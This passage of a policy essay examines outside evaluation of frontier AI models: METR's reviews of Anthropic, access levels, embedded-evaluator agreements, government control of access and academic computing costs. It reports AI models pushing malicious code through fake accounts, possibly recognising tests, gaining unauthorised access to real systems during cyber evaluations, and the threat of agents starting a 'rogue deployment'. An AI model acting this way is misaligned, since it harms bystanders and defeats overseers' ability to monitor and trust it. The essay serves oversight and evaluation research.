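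A disagreement over AISI's July tests shows why depth of access matters. In those tests, Mythos 5 pushed malicious code on a real developer. AISI and Anthropic both investigated and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test. Repeating the same test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but running it with test awareness suppressed might.

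### What METR found with more and less access

METR examined frontier developers several times in 2026 with different amounts of access, so its reports are the nearest thing to a field trial.

In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The review relied on Anthropic's risk report and some unpublished material. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing could have affected the replies. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it automated research completely.

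METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR still judged the argument inadequate in its updated review, which anticipated changes to the public text. It did not need to see inside the model to make these criticisms, but it did need the survey evidence and the time to go through it properly.

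The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* required much more access. The four participating developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

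An ordinary customer could not have established the reassuring part of that conclusion, because some of the models were not on sale and some of the evidence concerned how the companies had built them. METR learned from information about the models' architecture that the most capable ones could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This makes it more likely that a company can catch a misbehaving agent by reading its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access and breadth of analysis let the organisation put an upper bound on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects".

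In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR had far less to work with when they reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment. Their fairly brief review relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, so their agreement offers little reassurance about the next, more capable model.

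METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covers another part of the August report. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, but it thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Deep access did not remove the uncertainty in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to that review. The evidence it describes had several plausible interpretations and left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers very unsure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public learned METR's judgement but could not check much of its basis.

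METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating of the risk in its May, October and November reviews. Access mainly changed METR's reasons for accepting the rating and the warnings it attached. These would have helped officials a lot in deciding when to tighten the rules, though little in deciding whether to block a model that week. Officials would have learned that safety depended on the models' limits and that a warning threshold might already have been passed. The comparison is rough because the reviews cover different subjects and periods, and METR's staff gained experience over time.

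### Leaks and accidents

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it may expose their secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines this objection for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. It draws on three workshops and consultations with individual experts, which involved 39 people in all.

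Each row of the Access–Risk Matrix is a kind of access, such as sending prompts, reading a model's internals or seeing its training data. Each column is a danger, such as theft, tampering or accidental exposure. A cell gets a high rating if that access would be an attacker's main means of causing that harm, a medium rating if it would help substantially, and a low rating if it would contribute only indirectly.

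Every kind of access carries some risk. Sending prompts rates high for jailbreaks and medium for theft, because a competitor can train a copy of a model on its answers. Reading the internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Write access, the ability to change a model's internals, is the riskiest kind and rates high for tampering, jailbreaks, use of the model as a weapon, and access that continues after it should have ended.

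These ratings are expert judgements, not accident statistics, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which supported the project, is one of the companies that would have to grant the access. The most relevant leak in their report is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model and the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. But an evaluator can do white-box work without a copy, by studying the model on the developer's servers or at its offices.

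Smaller leaks are harder to prevent. A skilled tester can work out some details of a model's architecture from token probabilities, which are part of AL2.

Hurel and colleagues also count fine-tuning as write access, the riskiest row of their grid. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Much of this disagreement probably depends on which copy of the model the evaluator changes. Tampering is dangerous because it affects everyone who later uses the altered model. If evaluators fine-tune a separate copy that the developer then deletes, no customer ever uses it. Hurel and colleagues similarly recommend isolated environments for fine-tuning, along with credentials that expire automatically. A malicious evaluator could still use the altered copy to cause harm during the test, so the developer would have to monitor its use.

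On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations in an outside partner's misconfigured test environment. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts that also showed internet access. The company noticed these in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for outside review helped uncover this incident before the reviewers had read anything.

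Five days after Anthropic's first disclosure, AISI reported its own accident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff test models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to learn what an attacker could do with them. In 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorized actions. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that none caused real-world harm.

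Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. Forty-three runs were plenty to reveal behaviour this common, but they would have had only a 4% chance of revealing something that happens once in 1,000 runs.

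The model caused the harm in these cases, whereas Hurel and colleagues concentrate on people who steal, misuse or mishandle a model. They mention misbehaving models but leave them largely outside their analysis, so their grid barely covers these accidents. The accidents also did not require white-box access. They required switching off filters, which is already part of AL1, and an internet connection. They therefore support strict containment standards at every access level, including in developers' own tests, but give little reason to keep evaluators away from a model's internals.

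Containment lowers the quality of the evidence. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects bystanders, but a sealed environment is less like the real world, and a model may recognise it more easily as a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A perfectly sealed test might have revealed these tendencies less clearly.

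### Measuring what depth is worth

Researchers could measure the value of deeper access by planting flaws in a model. A developer would prepare perhaps 20 versions. Some would have a backdoor, some would sandbag, some would misbehave once in 1,000 tries, and some would have no planted flaw. Teams of similar skill would then examine the versions with AL1, AL2 or AL3 access, without knowing which was which. At each level, half the teams would have one week and half would have four. The researchers would count the flaws each team found and its false alarms on the unaltered versions. Varying the time matters because teams usually need longer to use deeper access, and a study that gave everyone a week could make white-box methods look useless.

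Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so evaluators could also record, during real assessments, the shallowest access that would have been enough for each important finding. METR's criticism of the survey would count as a finding from documents, and its conclusion that the best models have to write down long reasoning would count as a finding from technical disclosure. After a serious incident, investigators could likewise determine the shallowest access that would have revealed the problem in advance.

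If teams with AL1 access and four weeks found nearly as many planted flaws as teams with AL3 access, the EU could get most of the benefit by holding developers to the 20 business days already in its Code. If only the AL3 teams identified the models that sandbagged, regulators would have a strong reason to insist on white-box access for the most capable models and to pay to secure it.

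## Who decides what outsiders may test and publish

Evaluators who want more access than ordinary customers have must accept the developer's terms. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms for embedded evaluators. Since June the American government has also had a say in who may use or test new models, so an outsider may need permission from both the developer and the government.

### From pledges to agreements

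In September, Dario Amodei, quoted by SE Gyges, said that every frontier developer should give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trained its models and the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he made it after details of the break-in at Hugging Face had shaken the field.

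Most employees can open many documents without asking, talk to people nearby and follow up on something odd that a colleague mentioned. To be "employee-like", outside researchers' access would have to include some of that freedom.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies signed, is less demanding. As Anthropic describes it, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. By that account, a company could comply by inviting one firm to answer one narrow question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds this claim about the Accord plausible but suspects that OpenAI is backing away from the stronger promise.

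Publication was a sticking point before either company announced its terms. In mid-October, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

### Anthropic's terms with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the arrival of a six-member METR team, which uses company equipment and a company workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive material but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero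 (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Under older terms, Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review of the company's argument about misalignment. The November assessment looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its terms were more generous to METR, which could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so readers could check less than they could in October.

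The most likely explanation is that METR had seen much more than the single document behind its October review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the November assessment, METR held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time from 12 August to 29 October. It began about a month before Amodei's pledge, so the pledge partly described something Anthropic was already doing.

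Deep access does not always lead to heavy redaction. METR's spring assessment of four developers also used unreleased models, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The subject of the research may affect redaction more than the depth of access does, because evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models is among the most valuable information it has.

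### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting their internal workings. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with the two OpenAI agreements whose public terms are most detailed.

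| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Transluce employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to the pledge; the first assessment took 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Systems open to view | Nearly the same tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, saved training versions, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
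| Main question | How far AI is speeding up research (first assessment) | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
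| Right to describe limits | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depend on them | Apollo may explain redactions, refusals and questions it could not assess | Transluce may say whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list its requests for access |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They may study at least one internal-only model, including its raw reasoning, but may publish results only about released models. This restriction is awkward because the main argument for giving evaluators access is that the public cannot test unreleased models. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board,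 will receive a full version of Transluce's findings. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee if OpenAI's staff and executives do not resolve them.

OpenAI intends METR to carry out two assessments. The first looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI chose the run, but the choice doesn't look self-serving, since outsiders would probably most want to see the largest one. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can repeat or change its experiments. It will be able to test relevant versions of the model and read records from training and monitoring. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on the second assessment, a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

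Goodfire's role is different because its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but officials should probably not count Goodfire as an embedded assessor, which leaves OpenAI with three rather than four.

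### A finding's path through Apollo's pilot

Apollo's agreement shows most clearly how an investigation moves from suspicion to publication. Its team will examine four claims in two stages and publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and one on testing, internal use and whether anyone would notice. If all six team members work full time for four months, the work will take roughly 100 person-weeks, nearly four times as many as METR's first assessment at Anthropic.

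Suppose the team suspects that a round of corrective training taught a model to hide its attempts to weaken OpenAI's monitoring. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant data, records of its corrections and the behaviour that its monitors flagged. It will also supply the tools and computing power for Apollo's own tests. If the evidence is in a version that OpenAI did not select, Apollo will have to ask for it.

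Suppose an engineer who worked on that training comes to the team with a concern. OpenAI keeps a list of employees it has approved in advance to talk to the evaluators. NPR reports that if the engineer is not on the list, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. The engineer would therefore have to report anything damaging with OpenAI's knowledge, which will deter some people.

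The engineer says that colleagues noticed the model's behaviour and carried on anyway. Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI (an attestation) or independent evidence such as a dated log. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule makes some sense, because engineers can be mistaken about work they saw only part of, and they would say less if every remark might appear in a public report. But it also requires a company to certify evidence against itself. It will work badly for a statement that colleagues saw the problem and ignored it, although it will work smoothly for background information, which hardly matters.

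OpenAI then reads the draft. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because almost any damaging detail about how OpenAI trains its models is also confidential, so the company could usually give confidentiality as its reason.

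In the worst case, readers would learn that Apollo Research believes the training rewarded concealment, and that OpenAI removed the records behind that belief and refused to confirm what an employee had said. A legislator could then demand the missing records, and journalists would have enough to write about. Apollo calls the right to explain such conditions and limits "meta-transparency", and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. The right makes suppression visible, but it does not let anyone else judge whether Apollo interpreted the records correctly.

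### The developers' reasons for redaction

Anthropic gives two general reasons for withholding safety information, misuse and commercial secrecy, and advocates of deep access already accept both. For the November assessment, it told METR more specifically that the redactions removed confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

The argument for redacting how a company speeds up its research is partly about safety. If AI is progressing dangerously fast, as Amodei argued in September, publishing those details would make matters worse. But a company would also make this argument to protect its lead. Both motives lead to the same redactions, so nobody can tell them apart from the published text.

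Outside testing also carries security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to some public models in March and probed its public-facing systems in May, with one failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. In August OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had acted outside the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. These incidents are good reasons to make evaluators work on a developer's own machines and to seal off dangerous tests, but they don't justify removing evidence from a finished report.

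The public version of Anthropic's August risk report differs slightly from the private one, and the difference shows what readers can miss. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

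The public sentence was accurate but incomplete. Readers would have thought Anthropic was confident it was below the line, when the company was unsure. METR estimates, using a slightly different measure, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. The public learned how the two versions differed only because an outsider had seen both and had the right to describe the difference.

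### The critics' objections

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues against relying on evaluators' verdicts. She sees little point yet in "verifying" developers' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and the science is too young. She argues that outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but she thinks they should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

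Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they now struggle to do because published accounts leave out the practical details. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the debate about standards. And publication would expose incompetent or overly friendly evaluators, who can otherwise avoid scrutiny because their evidence is confidential. Cotra admits that full transparency is not achievable. Even in the Hugging Face investigation, METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

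The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting. Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, while Anthropic wants to stop them from learning how to go faster. An evaluator could probably satisfy both when publishing a method of monitoring AI agents. That is hard with evidence about how AI speeds up AI research, because the figures that would let outsiders check the danger are often the ones that would help a competitor. METR partly solved this in the companion review by describing every redaction that was important to the review's conclusions without revealing the contents. For the main assessment, it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR says some redactions were difficult even to describe.

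Other critics object to how limited the access is. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow briefs and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx said employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. Saved versions of a model may show what it did, but messages are an obvious place to find out whether anyone at the company noticed and what they decided.

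Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful testing required "employee-equivalent access". It accepted less in November, so its announcement describes a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

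Both descriptions can be true, because evaluators can have deep access to a few things that the company picked. That is reasonable for a first pilot, and Transluce already expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but he still thinks the result falls short of what Altman promised. It would be worrying if evaluators had to earn each extension from the company they are judging and learned which kinds of requests it approves.

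Companies also exercise control by choosing their evaluators. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who may enter and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are sensible, but outsiders will not know whom OpenAI rejected unless someone discloses it. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. METR has also disclosed that it works from a research centre that houses some AI companies' employees. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was then in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

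### Washington's control over access

Within a month of the June executive order on voluntary 30-day vetting, the government was also influencing who could use new models after their release. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* on 26 June that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first. On the same day, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

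OpenAI went along with this but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." By July the lists of partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its OpenAI counterpart, Daybreak, also needed government approval, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

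These lists were for companies that defend software and infrastructure, but they also affected research. A university team that wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in the model's first days would have needed a place among those 20 or so customers. OpenAI had not named any of them, so outsiders could not tell whether the list included any independent researchers.

Some outside checking still happened. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and an executive at the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research that led to the order against Fable 5. He found no risks in it beyond those that other publicly available models also present. His finding supports Anthropic's account of the bypass, but it depended on one well-connected person seeing a document that most researchers could not see.

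In early September, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

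If that was the policy in April, it did not prevent Britain's AISI from publishing results on Mythos Preview within days of its announcement or from testing GPT-5.5. A request to wait is also weaker than a ban. But AISI's findings can influence a release only if it tests the model beforehand, and an American review that took the full 30 days could leave it no time to do so. Neither company replied when Kelly's publication, ITPro, asked for confirmation, and it remains unclear whether AISI received the three models after the American review.

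This weakens the case for government institutes as the main testers, at least outside the United States. Even Britain's AISI depends on the consent of two foreign companies and a foreign government. An American university with a customer account may sometimes get a new model before AISI does.

Early access also does not guarantee that outsiders can test the version released to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration to verify this, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word about the released model's safeguards.

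### What happened to ordinary academics

Most academics have no agreement with a developer. They buy access like anyone else, and the developer can change what they get. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said that questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry would go to a less capable model, to reduce the risk of cyberattacks and bioweapons. But if people used Fable 5 for frontier AI development, Anthropic planned to make the model perform worse in ways they could not see.

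*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic dropped the plan within days, after researchers objected. The measure would have hindered people who used Claude to train competing models, which Anthropic's terms of service forbid. Wanting to prevent that is understandable, but doing it secretly could have misled researchers. Suppose an academic measures how well Fable 5 can carry out AI research, and the model completes 60% of the tasks at full strength but 40% when Anthropic weakens it. The academic would publish 40%, and an official would conclude that automated AI research was further away than it was. Repeating the test would not reveal the error, because all ordinary customers would get the weakened model too.

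An open refusal does much less damage than a hidden change to an answer, because the researcher can count and report the refusal. The same is true of sending a question to a weaker model, provided the user can see which model answered. Embedded evaluators have negotiated the right to tell readers about the limits on their work, but an academic can report only the limits that the developer discloses. Developers could fix most of this by promising to notify users whenever a safeguard changes or weakens an answer. This would have almost no drawbacks, although it would give some help to people trying to get around the safeguards.

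The quick reversal shows that customers can influence a developer without formal rights, but they could complain only because Anthropic had announced the plan.

### A record of requests and redactions

People on both sides are guessing how independent the new arrangements are, because they argue from the terms and not from what happens under them. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that terms are a poor guide. A better guide would be a log in which the evaluator records, for each request, the date, what it asked for, whether the developer granted, narrowed or refused it, how long the answer took, the reason given, and whether the outcome changed any conclusion. Transluce has promised to report some of this, namely what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its findings. It will also describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator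 Forum.

The log should cover redactions and attestations in the same way. The most useful comparison is between evidence favourable to the developer and evidence unfavourable to it. For example, evaluators across several assessments might submit 40 equally confidential pieces of evidence, 20 of each kind, and the developer might redact 5 favourable pieces and 13 unfavourable ones. If the developer redacted without regard to kind, a gap at least that large in that direction would arise only about 1% of the time.

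It is hard to judge whether two findings are equally confidential. A flaw in a safeguard may deserve more secrecy than a success because attackers could use it, so some imbalance in what is redacted would be legitimate. Someone allowed to read the full evidence would have to rate how sensitive each piece was, ideally before learning what the evaluator concluded from it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have Transluce's complete report and could do this for that one pilot, although the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation. Outsiders would find a government institute's ratings more convincing, unless the government had ordered the redaction.

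The record would also have to include decisions that evaluators' reports leave out: which organisations and individual staff a developer turned away, which employees it refused to let evaluators interview, and whether it renewed access after criticism. Renewal may be the best single test of Gyges's warning that a company will simply remove a troublesome evaluator. The warning would look exaggerated if evaluators who publish unwelcome findings come back as often, and with as much access, as those who publish welcome ones. Only a handful of agreements are in force, so that comparison will take several years to mean much. Governments could contribute sooner by publishing the dates when they asked a developer to withhold a model from a tester and when they lifted the request, which would settle whether AISI ever received the September models.

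## Whether a shortage of computing power keeps academics from policy questions

Researchers need computing power even when they don't need special permission from a developer. An academic can investigate some aspects of a frontier model for less than $100, but training a comparable model would cost tens of millions of dollars.

### What four kinds of research cost

The cheapest research is sending a model questions and reading its answers, which developers charge for by the token. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). At those prices, sending 3,000 questions costs $90 if each question and each answer takes 500 tokens. That many questions gives a researcher a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 tries.

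Harder questions cost more because the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task at its highest effort setting, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. At those rates, 3,000 tasks would cost about $10,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $23,000 with Claude Fable 5.1.

Agent tests cost even more because the model works through many steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a cost of roughly $85 for one 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, using Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten attempts would cost $850, which many research groups could afford. But running 3,000 attempts to look for a problem that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would cost about $255,000.

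Academics can save money by giving the model fewer tokens, but then it looks less capable than it is. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised a model's success rate on its hacking tests by about the same amount. When the budget is small, the longest tasks are the first on which the model runs out of tokens.

Comparing several models multiplies the cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that repeating every test eight times would have cost about $320,000. The repeats matter to anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with public services. In one customer-service test the article cites, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed consistently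 over eight runs.

Researchers who download an open-weight model pay for chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), instead of tokens. *AgentHER* (2026) describes a light form of fine-tuning that took 4.4 hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. At the paper's price of $1.05 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $37.

The largest open-weight models need far more hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2,400 gigabytes of memory, enough to fill 30 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At Hugging Face's assumed price of $2.50 per H100-hour, keeping the model running would cost $75 an hour, or $54,000 for a 30-day month.

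Training a large model from scratch costs far more. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train. If an H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, the training would take 2.9 million chip-hours and cost about $7 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Hugging Face puts the cost for frontier models at $50 million to $100 million.

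| Kind of work | Approximate cost | Policy questions it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a model | $90 for 3,000 short questions; $10,000 to $23,000 for 3,000 hard ones | Does the model refuse dangerous requests? Does it serve some groups worse? Did an update change its behaviour? |
| Running long agent tests | $850 for ten simulated attacks; $40,000 to compare nine models once | Can the model hack or do research on its own? How reliable is it? |
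| Studying or retraining an open-weight model | From $37 for light fine-tuning to $54,000 a month for one of the largest models | How easily can people remove safeguards? Do white-box tests find hidden problems? |
| Training a large model from scratch | About $7 million for a strong open-weight model of 2025; $50 million or more at the frontier | Which training methods or data produce dangerous behaviour at full scale? |

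Academics can use small models to study the questions in the last row, although the answers may not hold for large ones. An ordinary research grant can cover most of the other work. The exceptions are searches for rare failures in agents, repeated comparisons of many models, and research on the internals of the largest open-weight models.

### What academics have

In a 2024 survey of academics, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent cloud computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on that survey in November 2026, and there seems to be no comparable survey of what academics had that year.

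*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best newer study, but it mostly describes the same period. Its authors collected papers about large general-purpose models that leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors, who reported on 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight. The number of GPUs per paper hardly changed over the period, although the share of conference papers about such models rose from 2% to 35%.

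Published papers are a poor guide to how much a shortage of chips limits research, because projects abandoned for lack of chips don't get published. Papers also often understate how many chips their authors used. Hao and colleagues compared published and self-reported GPU counts for 140 papers, and in 46% of them the author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated.

More than 500 researchers answered an older survey about what held them back. According to *Resource Democratization*, they were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about computing power. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that the heaviest users of computing power worried most about it, and concludes that computing power is not "an all-purpose lever" for progress in AI. Researchers answered the survey before long agent tests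 became common, so a new one might well find more of them worried about cost.

Researchers can also want more chips when they already have enough to answer a question. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that even there his team's main complaint was wanting more GPUs.

Four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, so a typical academic group with recent chips can study a mid-sized model such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but not Qwen3.8. A group testing a closed model needs only money for tokens, but that money is unevenly spread. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the best-funded tenth of American computing departments with doctoral programmes rose from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million in the most recent year, while it stayed almost flat at the poorer end. In the 2025 financial year, the National Science Foundation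 (NSF) made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

Some academics find cheaper ways to run frontier models. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests whether agents can forecast world events, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through coding subscriptions at about $220 a month each, and estimated that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. A policy study could do the same, but it would depend on a consumer product whose usage limits the developer can change at any time.

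### NAIRR from pilot to operations centre

The American government's main response to unequal access to computing power is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, as required by President Biden's executive order on AI. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) lists 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, which contribute computing time, data, models and expertise in kind. The original partners included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

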